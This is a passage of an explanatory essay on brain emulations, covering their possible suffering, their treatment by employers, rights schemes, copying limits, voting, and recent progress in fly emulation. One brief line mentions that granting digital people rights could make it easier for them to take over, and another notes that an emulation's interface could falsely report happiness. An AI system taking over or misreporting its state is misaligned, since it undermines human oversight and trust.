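qntm later published an essay under the title "'Lena' isn't about uploading". *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the essay on the website MetaFilter, begins with a reader's remark that an earlier thread had barely touched on what the story implied about present-day reality. Employers already treat some people as disposable, which makes it easier to believe that they would treat ems that way too. But even badly treated human workers can usually remember what happened last month and warn the next person hired.

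### What is different about San Junipero

"San Junipero" (2016), another episode of *Black Mirror*, has a much happier ending. Elderly people can visit a simulated seaside town for a few hours a week and move there permanently when they die. Yorkie, who has been paralyzed for about forty years, decides to stay. Kelly, who is terminally ill, hesitates because her husband chose to die without going there, but eventually joins Yorkie. The residents are young again, have one another for company, and can end their lives in the town whenever they want.

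The sunshine and pop music explain some of the contrast with "White Christmas", but the emulations also live on different terms. Kelly tries the town and then chooses it for herself, while Greta chooses a life of housework for somebody else. Nobody in San Junipero has to work for whoever runs the machine. The company presumably earns its money from residents who like the place, so it has a reason to keep them happy, whereas Greta's supplier has to satisfy only the original Greta.

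Kelly still doesn't hold her own file. Near the end, a robot arm places her mind and Yorkie's in a company's huge wall of hardware. She can leave only if the company deletes her when she asks and has kept no spare copy. The same hardware could presumably run her alone in a white room. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might regard the residents as assets. The company chooses to give Kelly what Greta's copy lacks, and a new owner might choose differently.

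Hospital patients also depend on institutions that could abuse them, and most people accept this. But relatives can visit a patient and check on her, and nobody can secretly copy her.

### Early emulations that go wrong

An em could also suffer without anyone intending it. Hanson expected that models that fell slightly short of being uploads, for instance by getting the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Engineers may not know which details matter until they run a version without them.

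In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg considers how researchers should behave while they don't know whether emulations can feel. The problem would arise first with animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example of pinching an emulated mouse's tail. A good emulation will react as a real mouse does, but the reaction doesn't show whether it feels pain. His precautionary rule, which BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. A laboratory could then pinch the emulated mouse only if it would be allowed to pinch a real one.

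The rule makes sense because a researcher who gives simulated painkillers to an emulated mouse that feels nothing wastes only a little effort, but if the mouse can feel and she gives it none, she hurts an animal, and perhaps thousands of copies of it.

Sandberg doesn't think small models are automatically safe. CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, worried him because its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism than some far larger simulations. He also pointed out that laboratories have a motive to believe simulations can't feel, since that belief saves work and avoids conflict. Once people decide that something doesn't matter morally, they find it painful to reconsider.

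Applying the rule to damaged human emulations could become very expensive. If doctors may not end the life of a biological person with the same illness, Sandberg reasons, researchers may not switch off the emulation either. They could accumulate many "patients" who use a lot of computing, teach nobody anything and have no realistic chance of a cure. Unlike hospitals, researchers can pause a patient until somebody can repair the model. A paused em doesn't suffer, but a project might lose its funding and never restart the em, and BioEdge asks whether emulations could claim a right to run from time to time.

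Sandberg's rule is clear when an em's situation resembles one that a person or an animal could be in, but it helps less with "Lena". No doctor can restart a patient from an earlier state, so medical ethics has no established answer about whether anyone may do this to Acevedo, or how often. The rule would also restrict research for no benefit if Tononi is right that ems on ordinary computers feel nothing. As long as nobody knows whether he is, it seems reasonable to accept that restriction to avoid torturing people by accident.

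### Suffering at very large scale

Someone with an em's file needs only more computers to torture more copies, whereas a human torturer needs a cell for each prisoner and guards to watch them. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discuss where this could lead in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They argue that very advanced AI could either cause or prevent outcomes with vastly more severe suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Even Acevedo's 152 billion years would fall far short of that scale. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites their paper alongside the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning of a "suffering explosion", which would be hard to control because nobody can reliably tell which machines suffer.

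In an online discussion, a reader of *The Age of Em* argued that, given enough time, some copy of almost any upload will fall into the hands of a sadist, who may never let it go. Small risks do add up over time, and an em with a 1 in 100,000 chance of capture each year has about a 1 per cent chance of being captured within a thousand years and a 63 per cent chance within 100,000. The reader asked, half-seriously, to be talked out of the conclusion that altruists should destroy people's brains before anyone could scan them.

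One reply was that if enough time makes capture almost certain, it should make escape almost certain too. This reply is weak for ems, because a copy that escapes does nothing for the copies left behind, and the sadist still has the file. A better reply was that the same argument would apply to biological people who never aged. In parts of the world where capture and enslavement were once a serious risk, the risk is now tiny. The annual risk to an em could also fall, and if it fell fast enough, most ems would never be captured however long they lived.

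Hanson joined the discussion and said that since torture isn't usually profitable, it would make up only a small fraction of em experience, even if some cruel people were rich. Suppose he is right, and a trillion free ems have lives worth +1 each while a million stolen copies have lives worth −10,000 each. On the total view, the stolen copies subtract 10 billion from 1,000 billion, a loss of 1 per cent, and the world is still very good.

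Not everybody would accept that sum. Sotala and Gloor mention Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens leave when they find out. Anyone who sides with them will think that a trillion pleasant lives can't make up for a million tortured ones. But if no amount of happiness could justify a risk of torture, it would be hard to justify having children today, since any child might be kidnapped.

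Fiction does not help estimate how large the fraction would be. Banks, Brooker and qntm show that a harm is possible by describing the steps that lead to it, and readers can judge whether each step could happen. But authors choose these cases because they are horrible, just as Brooker chose Kelly and Yorkie because they are touching. Estimating how common abuse would be requires knowing how many people would want to mistreat ems, what it would cost them, and how often they would be caught.

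### Whether willing workers would make coercion pointless

Most employers want work done and have no interest in cruelty for its own sake. Hanson suspected in 1994 that human values are varied and flexible enough for employers to find people who would do almost any job willingly, without torture. He and Caplan later disagreed about how docile those people would be, but both thought willing workers are less trouble for their employers.

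A hypothetical translator produces 100 pages in each week she works if her owner treats her well, which includes giving her one week off in every four. She therefore averages 75 pages a week. If her owner instead threatens her and allows no weeks off, she works resentfully and produces 60 pages a week, so in this example the owner gets more work by treating her well.

The operators in "Lena" have found a method more profitable than treating workers well. They can promise the translator a holiday at the end of the third week, get 100 pages a week from her until then, and restart her from the beginning on the last evening. She is as willing as the well-treated translator but never takes her holiday. So even if Hanson is right that willing workers produce more than coerced ones, the workers may get nothing in return.

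Resetting removes the reason that a selfish employer would otherwise have to keep his word. Suppose that keeping a promise costs him g now, and that breaking it would cost him L in lost output every week from then on. If he values each week at a fraction δ of the week before, it pays him to keep the promise when

g < δL ÷ (1 − δ)

Suppose the translator's owner loses 100 pages if she takes her week off, but if he cancels it, her average output falls permanently from 75 pages a week to 60. Then g is 100 and L is 15. With δ at 0.99, the right-hand side is 1,485, which is greater than g, so he lets her have the holiday. If he can restart her, she never learns that he cheated her, so L is zero and he always does better by breaking the promise.

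This trick works only if the employer doesn't need her to remember the past three weeks. If she is negotiating a treaty or running a laboratory, restarting her erases most of what makes her useful. He could save a new file after her training, but her knowledge would soon be out of date. An em in a job like that can learn how her employer behaves and hold it against him, which gives her some bargaining power. Unfortunately, Hanson expects most em work to be short tasks that aren't worth remembering.

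Resets also weaken one of Hanson's arguments against owning ems. He wrote in 1994 that it might be "especially unwise" to treat uploads as property, because slaves and other segregated classes tend to rebel. Acevedo's copies rebel after about 400 hours, but their owners have little to fear because no copy can build on the previous one's rebellion.

### Locks, laws and inspectors

If employers' self-interest won't protect these ems, they need some other protection. Encryption works well for an em stored as a file, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt her to run her, so whoever controls the machine can usually get at her mind. Methods for computing with encrypted data exist, but they are far slower. An em who owns her computer would therefore be much safer than one who rents. Encryption would also help criminals, and Hanson mentions that people might use it to hide illegal copying.

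Acevedo's trouble in "Lena" begins when the courts deny him control over who can run his file. Had they ruled for him, reputable firms would have had to stop running it without his permission. The law would also need to let originals or other copies sue on behalf of a captive em, because she can't testify about anything that happened before her last reset. Later proposals for digital people's rights address some of these problems.

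In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulations is more a matter of designing good institutions than of individual ethics. He thinks several competing institutions would be more likely to succeed than one central authority. An em whose only protector turned against her would have nowhere to go. But moving away from a bad host frees her only if the host deletes his copy of her. If he secretly keeps one, that version of her is still his prisoner, so competition between hosts would also require a way to check what they keep.

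Inspectors would find large operations much more easily than small ones. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If hardware ever became that efficient, a million enslaved ems would draw 20 megawatts, and their owner would have to explain the electricity use and get rid of the heat. A person tormenting a single em in a spare room would use only 20 watts, about as much as a light bulb.

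## 2020 to 2023: Emulated lives that are protected or designed to go well

The laws and inspectors described so far are meant to protect ems from thieves and bad employers. A few writers go further and ask how well ems could live if people settled the rules, and perhaps the design of the minds, before the first em woke up.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) that a future with ems could be far better or far worse than the present. His term "digital people" covers ems and any other software minds that deserve human rights. *The Age of Em* inspired much of the essay, though he finds the book too specific and doubts that a real em society would look much like the one it describes. For most of the essay he assumes that ems are conscious and already have human rights, which settles two of the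 five assumptions in the ems' favour.

### What copying and control could do for an em

Like Hanson, Karnofsky expects copying and speed to bring explosive economic growth. His ideas about what ems could learn are more original. Today, someone who wonders whether meditation would make her happier can read studies comparing meditators with non-meditators, but the two groups differ in many other ways. An em could make a copy, have it meditate for several years at high speed, and ask how it went. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies that move to Chicago, and any copy that regretted the move could replace itself with another copy of the one who stayed. Karnofsky hopes such experiments would make people much better at finding friends, love and happiness.

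But if an em tries ten careers through ten copies and nine are miserable, nine people have had bad years so that others could choose well. Karnofsky suggests that copies might cooperate for the sake of a pleasant retirement, or because they care about one another as they do about themselves, and he warns that weak rules on consent would allow enormous abuse. The experiments also couldn't show what makes a life good, because the happiest copy might not be the one who got what she wanted.

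Hanson had already said that ems needn't feel hunger or pain. Karnofsky adds that a virtual town's program can make assault impossible by never sending the signals that correspond to a punch or a gunshot. That protects an em only if she controls her surroundings or can trust the person who does.

The same control could prevent a whole society from changing. A ruler could program the town to reset itself, inhabitants included, to an earlier saved state whenever somebody else was about to take power. Only people outside could interfere, and they might be light years away from the computer. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but he notes that resets could also keep dictators out or preserve certain rights permanently. He therefore thinks the early years with ems could irreversibly determine which kind of future follows.

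### A contract to go on running

Karnofsky's minimum for a good outcome is that the law protects every em's basic human rights. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a companion piece on his blog, gives an example of how that might work. A few tens of thousands of adults upload. A private company owns the computer they run on, but nobody owns the ems, who start with these protections:

- Each em has a prepaid contract to keep running for a long time, say until 100 years after her original's birth.
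- Someone must tell her that she is an em and how to contact key people.
- Her first surroundings must contain no violence and plenty of virtual food, and she has some money in the bank.
- The company can't make significant changes to her surroundings without her consent.
- It must stop running her if she asks.
- She may copy herself only if each copy gets a similar guarantee. Copies have rights of their own and owe their creator nothing.

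The contract would change Hanson's economy more than anything else on this list. If hardware costs 4,000 a year, as in the lawyer example, a copy of a thirty-year-old would need 280,000 in advance to run for 70 years, ignoring interest and falling computer prices. At that price, a plumber would not make a hundred copies to do one day's jobs.

However, a guarantee intended to give a copy a long life would have to count the time she experiences rather than calendar time. Otherwise, after the day's work, the plumber could retire each copy to a thousandth of human speed for the rest of the 70 years. That would cost about 280, and the copy would experience about 26 days.

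When the contract runs out, the company may switch her off unless she can pay for more time. She has had decades to save, but few ems in Hanson's economy earn enough to save. The scenario's rules protect her indefinitely only if they also slow the copying.

### More welfare from the same resources

Rights can stop an em's life from going badly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how much better than a human life a digital one could be, and what resources that would take. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, which Robert Nozick called a "utility monster". They list nine ways a digital mind could become one. Several require redesigning the mind, so the last column below shows which are open to a faithful em, meaning one that reproduces a human brain as it is.

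| Route | Source of the extra welfare | Open to a faithful em? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Many new minds in a short time | Yes |
| Cheap running | Less energy and fewer goods per year of life | Yes, if hardware is cheap enough |
| Fast running | More experienced years per calendar year | Yes |
| Better balance of feeling | Less pain, boredom and loss of interest | Partly, through comfortable surroundings |
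| Wider range of pleasure | Joys beyond what human brains can feel | No |
| Easily met desires | Wants that cost almost nothing to satisfy | Only by choosing people with modest wants |
| Stronger desires | More at stake when a want is met | No |
| Knowledge, friendship, achievement | More of each than a human life can hold | Partly, through extra time |
| Size of mind | Larger or smaller minds, if they yield more welfare for their cost | No |

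Shulman and Bostrom think designers could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves its chances nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A faithful em would inherit this imbalance from the human brain.

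Easily met desires are simpler to arrange. A mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would always have what it wanted. Many desire theorists would refuse to count such an odd wish, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could give the mind ordinary wishes for love and knowledge, and a virtual world that fulfils them using few resources. The mind's satisfaction would be close to Peer's with his table legs, and anyone who thought Peer's life had lost its meaning will have the same doubt about this one.

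*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, suggests that a mind that never got bored of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. A hedonist could approve of such a life, but it might be worse than a human's on theories that require a balance of goods. The critique also argues that copying doesn't belong on the list, because having more minds is not a more efficient use of resources.

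### One budget, spent four ways

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that sustains a human for one month could run ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind would then be 120 times cheaper to sustain. In an invented example of what this means for welfare, a human's year costs 12,000 and is worth 50 to her. At that ratio, an em's year costs 100.

1. Spend the 12,000 on ems whose lives are as good as the human's. It pays for 120 years of em life at 50 each, a total of 6,000.
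2. Spend it all on speed for one em. If costs rise in proportion to speed, she lives 120 years in one calendar year. The total is still 6,000, but she gets all of it.
3. Redesign the mind. If the human's 50 consists of 70 in pleasure minus 20 in pain, a mind without the pain gets 70 a year, and 120 years of such life come to 8,400.
4. Double the strength of its pleasures as well. The total is now 16,800, or 336 times what the human got from the same money.

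Speed adds nothing to the total, but it matters to people who want to improve existing lives and see no value in creating new ones. Without extra speed, an em could do little more with great wealth than a rich human can.

Most of the gain comes from ems being cheap to run, which would also be true of a faithful em. Redesign multiplies the total by only 2.8. But the result depends heavily on hardware prices. At the lawyer's 4,000 a year, 12,000 buys three years of em life, worth 150.

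The Arb critique criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for giving little evidence that running a digital mind would be cheap, and the estimates that Cold Takes cites show how uncertain the cost is. One researcher's best guess is that matching what a brain does would have taken about ten $10,000 computers in 2021. His high estimate is a machine costing about $1 trillion.

Low costs also make it possible to create more bad lives. If each year of em life is worth −1, the same 12,000 produces a total of −120. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that any agreement between humans and digital minds should include preventing the efficient production of misery, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off.

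### Sharing with humans

A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should give everything they own to the super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent. They suggest that ordinary humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, while on the total view it would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's world output. The Arb critique fairly objects that nobody has shown where the 90 per cent comes from. The figure presumably depends on people gaining little from extra wealth once they are extremely rich.

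Humans would have to justify keeping a share that ems could use more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom say that very different minds may deserve different treatment, but that brain emulations are too much like us for this to apply. They propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Someone who accepts Tononi's theory could agree and still give ems on ordinary computers nothing, because on that theory those ems would not have the same experience.

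Designers could also create minds that are glad to protect human property. Some object that nobody should engineer a child's loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom answer that the programmers of a new mind have to give it some preferences, and there may be no obvious default. But an em has a default, which is the values of the person who was scanned. Anyone who wanted loyal ems would have to scan loyal people or alter the ems of other people, and Shulman and Bostrom's answer doesn't justify altering them.

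### Why a guaranteed income runs out

Many people think that the state should support those who can't find work, that everyone is entitled to equal support, and that people may have as many children as they like. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ems who copy freely would make it impossible to honour all three, a problem even for people who don't accept utilitarianism.

Let s be the yearly income that the state first pays each em, D the time in which its budget doubles, and d the time in which the em population doubles. If the state divides the whole budget equally, each em's income after time t is

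s · 2^(t/D − t/d)

The income holds steady only if the population grows no faster than the budget. The table starts with a million ems who each receive 10,000 a year. In it, the budget doubles every year, which is much faster than any country has managed, and the population doubles every month.

| Months | Ems | Yearly budget | Income per em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |
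| 1 | 2 million | 10.6 billion | about 5,300 |
| 2 | 4 million | 11.2 billion | about 2,800 |
| 6 | 64 million | 14.1 billion | about 220 |
| 12 | 4,096 million | 20 billion | about 5 |

If hardware costs 4,000 a year, the income stops covering it after about six weeks. Factories might not build computers that fast, but even if this limited the ems to one doubling every six months, the money would still run short after 16 months. The scheme also encourages the copying that would make it collapse, because a clan gains 6,000 a year from each new copy as long as the state gives that copy 10,000 and running it costs 4,000.

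The Arb critique points out that equal treatment doesn't have to mean equal payments, since many countries give disabled people extra support and few people call that unfair. The state could likewise pay humans more because food costs more than electricity. That might save the humans, but after a year of free copying, the ems' hardware alone would cost over 16 trillion a year, far more than the budget of 20 billion.

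### Limiting copies, or paying for them in advance

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining a machine that lets humans make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict its use, so they could impose the same restriction on ems without treating them as inferior. One method is to issue permits. In the example, a state that wanted to keep the income at 10,000 could allow one million new ems in the first year, whereas free copying would create 4,095 million.

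Permits would also support wages, because they limit the number of workers. But like Hughes's minimum wage, they would reward hidden copying and prevent some lives worth living. Auctioning the permits would favour the clans that earn most per copy, so selection would continue more slowly. Allocating them by lottery would weaken selection but reduce output somewhat.

Another method is to require anyone who creates a copy to provide enough money to support it. At 5 per cent interest, a fund of 80,000 would pay 4,000 a year for hardware indefinitely. The effect on wages depends on whether the creator can recover the money from the copy.

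If the copy has to repay the lender, little changes. The fund covers her hardware, she owes 4,000 a year in interest, and she can still accept the 5,000 wage from the lawyer example. But she is safer in one respect, because if she can't find work, the fund keeps her running and the lender bears the loss. That would prevent many of the deaths that troubled Armstrong.

If a copy owes her creator nothing, as in Karnofsky's scenario, few people would make copies for profit. Most would make them because they want the copy to exist, as parents do with children. The population could then grow only as fast as people were willing to give away 80,000 for each copy, and wages could stay well above subsistence for a long time. Selection would still favour clans that saved to endow more copies. But each copy would start life with an income, unlike Hanson's lawyers.

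A copy's willingness to go without any of this would not be a good reason to let her. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims offered "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They want rules against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

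### How many votes a clan should have

In a country with 100 million human voters, a clan that made 101 million copies could win every election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a democracy must either restrict their creation or give up one person, one vote.

Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) shows that the two obvious rules for allotting votes and welfare fail if a mind can be one individual on Monday, divide into a thousand on Tuesday, and merge back into one on Wednesday. If every copy gets a vote and a welfare cheque, the mind can divide just before an election or a payment. If the thousand copies share one vote and one cheque, any copy that wants a separate life will be poor and almost voteless, and its only way out may be to merge with the others, which could be much like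 dying.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her own vote with her copies. This removes the incentive to copy for votes and seems fair when the copy was made yesterday, but much less fair when an em has spent thirty years in a different city and disagrees with her clan about everything. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that a humanlike digital mind has much the same interest as a human in having a say over the rules it lives under. An em who shares one vote with a million copies would hardly have such a say.

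Copies could instead earn a full vote after, say, twenty years of separate experience. But copies running at a thousand times human speed would reach that in about a week, so the clan could still gain votes by making them a week or so before an election.

The reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion who proposed treating each clan as one citizen had a better answer. A yearly quota, tied to economic growth, would limit how many copies could leave their clans and become citizens. Copies still waiting could stay with the clan or run very slowly until a place opened, and something like child protective services would remove copies from abusive clans. Another reader asked how that could work if clans were allowed to delete their own members, since they could then use deletion as a threat. The proposal seems workable only if clans lose that power, but they would then have to support every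 copy they make, which would be another reason to require the money in advance.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons a self-copying system contains. They raise the possibility of humans and artificial persons living under separate constitutions, as nations do. This would avoid counting ems against human voters, but the ems would still have to decide how to count one another.

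### Whether anyone should expect these protections

Neither Karnofsky nor Shulman and Bostrom predict that things will go this way. Karnofsky's scenario begins with "prescient regulation", and he says he tilted it towards optimism so that it wouldn't immediately turn into a dystopia. Shulman and Bostrom write that describing a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish is easier than stopping either side from later trampling the other. They make a good case that such a future is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is.

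These protections may not come by themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and warns that granting them some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. A broadly worded law of that kind might also apply to ems.

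In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within ten years of the first one, but only limited support for full civil rights. They disagreed about whether digital minds' welfare would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a trained AI system, and people might feel more sympathy for an em with a dead relative's memories and voice. The sample probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously.

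As Hanson told Hughes, enforcement would have to reach private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and think the law may also have to cover a digital mind's private thoughts if that mind can create conscious beings there and mistreat them. A country that limited copying would also have to worry about neighbours that didn't, the problem that led Bostrom to consider a singleton.

The rules would then have to last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions keep their historical frequency but happen at digital speed, a human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them. Suppose ems run at a thousand times human speed and have one upheaval every 200 years of their own time. They would have five upheavals per calendar year, or 350 during a contract of 70 calendar years. If each upheaval has a 1 per cent chance of cancelling everyone's contracts, an em's contract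 has about a 3 per cent chance of lasting the full term.

Bostrom and Shulman therefore want extremely stable institutions, perhaps with exact copies of trusted minds to enforce the constitution. They also advise against making many permanent choices early, in case people later recognise a mistake they can no longer undo. The first legislators would have to decide which protections for ems to make permanent while they still knew very little about how ems live.

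## 2024 to 2026: If machines do the work before emulations arrive

Prepaid contracts and copying permits matter most if employers want ems as workers. Hanson expected employers to want vast numbers of them, because he thought ems would arrive before any other machine could think as well as a person. In an older Overcoming Bias post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century. He wrote that even if they took many centuries, they would still come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, which would also take centuries at past rates of progress.

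By late 2026, conventional AI was well ahead of brain emulation. If it stays ahead, ems will enter an economy that has little use for their labour.

### How far emulation has got

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that it contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

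Emulating a mammal is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping them. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so in a mammal for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from worms, fish and flies how to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry.

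Brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 report with Zanichelli, now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. He credits a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that corrects most tracing errors, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

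A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so his estimate comes to $1.43 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, so the forecast depends on the cost falling another seventyfold. Even at $1.43 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost over $120 billion. Schons expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades".

Computers can already run a very rough simulation of a brain the size of a human's. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

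Learning may be the hardest part to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory. Scientists understand much less about how connections change over hours and days, and they can't watch this closely in a living brain because the methods that show single synapses destroy the tissue. The post compares an em with slightly wrong rules for these changes to a person on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same but has altered moods and learns differently. Such an em could seem fine at first and go wrong over the following months.

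### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. The company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, called the fly the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

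The company's engineers were more careful. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop built mostly from other people's published models:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. A simplified model of the fly's brain, based on the FlyWire map, runs for 15 milliseconds.
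3. The program reads a few hand-picked neurons out of the more than 1,000 that carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into an instruction such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers that can already walk and groom carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

So the brain model chooses among a few behaviours, and other software performs them. Eon Systems also says that the fly's visual activity is "somewhat decorative", and that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Preserving Hope argues that a short script that made the body groom if dusty, feed if it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

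About two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. After they trained a network to translate between the two, the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says nobody can tell whether Eon's fly is more accurate than a random network, because the company hasn't published enough detail. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

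Two of the company's advisers were unhappy with the announcement. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had warned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Hanson reposted Hayworth's comment.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes stricter tests, such as whether the digital fly has one particular fly's memories and whether its inner sense of direction works like a real fly's. Eon has shown neither. An em that behaved convincingly would need similar tests before anyone trusted its report that it was happy, because a well-trained interface could make it seem happy even if it wasn't.

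### Work that machines already do

Machines now prove mathematical results that people had failed to prove. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes an existential crisis among mathematicians as AI tools get better at this. The latest shock was a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a batch of other results.

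Ordinary jobs had changed less. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reported in April that AI still failed at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects, though newer models may do better. The economist Luis Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI had so far helped workers more than it had replaced them. Even translators, whose trade many people had expected to disappear, had not lost work overall.

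Machines can't yet do every job, but they are much closer to that than anyone is to emulating a person. According to the forum post, human-level AI should arrive within twenty years, and probably within ten, and it is very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. By the post's estimate, if such AI arrived tomorrow, a human em would still take about six months at best, and more realistically over a year. Better software can't make tissue absorb chemicals much faster, and nobody sensible would scan a person before testing the whole process on mice.

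Ems could still arrive before human-level AI, as Hanson expected, if AI stalled for several decades while brain mapping kept getting cheaper. But if the post is right, ems could arrive soon after human-level AI, when machines would already be doing the work.

### What Hanson says now

In 2026 Hanson still gave a talk called "The Age of Em" at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, but his newer writing on wages no longer depends on ems coming first. In *AI is Acceleration*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that once AI can replace nearly all human labour, wages should fall to what it costs to keep an AI running, which is far less than a human needs. He mentions ems only in passing, as another population that could grow very fast, and advises people to insure against suddenly losing their jobs.

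Hanson also treats AIs as descendants, and says that people in the past made sacrifices for descendants whose values they disliked. The posts in his *Archive* from September and October 2026 are mostly about how cultures drift, but one is titled "Don't Other AIs".

He used to ask for the same tolerance towards ems, but his reasons for thinking that their lives would be good don't apply well to AIs. Ems would enjoy friendship and take pride in their work because they would be copies of people who did, whereas an AI that drafts contracts may enjoy nothing. In the same post, Hanson admits that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, and that AI may change quickly enough to make the question harder.

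### Who would pay to run an em

In Hanson's 1994 argument, lenders pay for more copies until wages fall to an em's running costs. If a machine could do the work for less than that, they wouldn't make even the first loan. Suppose an em's hardware costs 4,000 a year, as in the lawyer example, and an AI can do the same work for 400. Clients would pay only 400, so a copied lawyer would earn 3,600 a year less than its hardware costs.

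The real gap could be much wider at first. The forum post estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, mainly because the state of every synapse has to stay in memory. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $350 million a year. If prices halved every two years, that annual cost would take about 33 years to fall to $4,000.

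The chip estimate is rough, and better methods could shrink it. Its details are in an appendix that, according to the post, an AI system mostly wrote. There is still good reason to expect ems to cost more than AI, because an AI only has to get the contract right, while an em has to reproduce a brain's machinery in enough detail to remain the same person.

Hanson gives a partial answer in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that people are losing to machines partly because brain software is stuck on hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same improving hardware as other software, so they could compete on their merits. They might keep some jobs that human minds do best, but only where their advantage was large enough to justify the extra computing they need.

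Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why growth might not rescue wages. It starts from a formula for output like Hanson's, with land added:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

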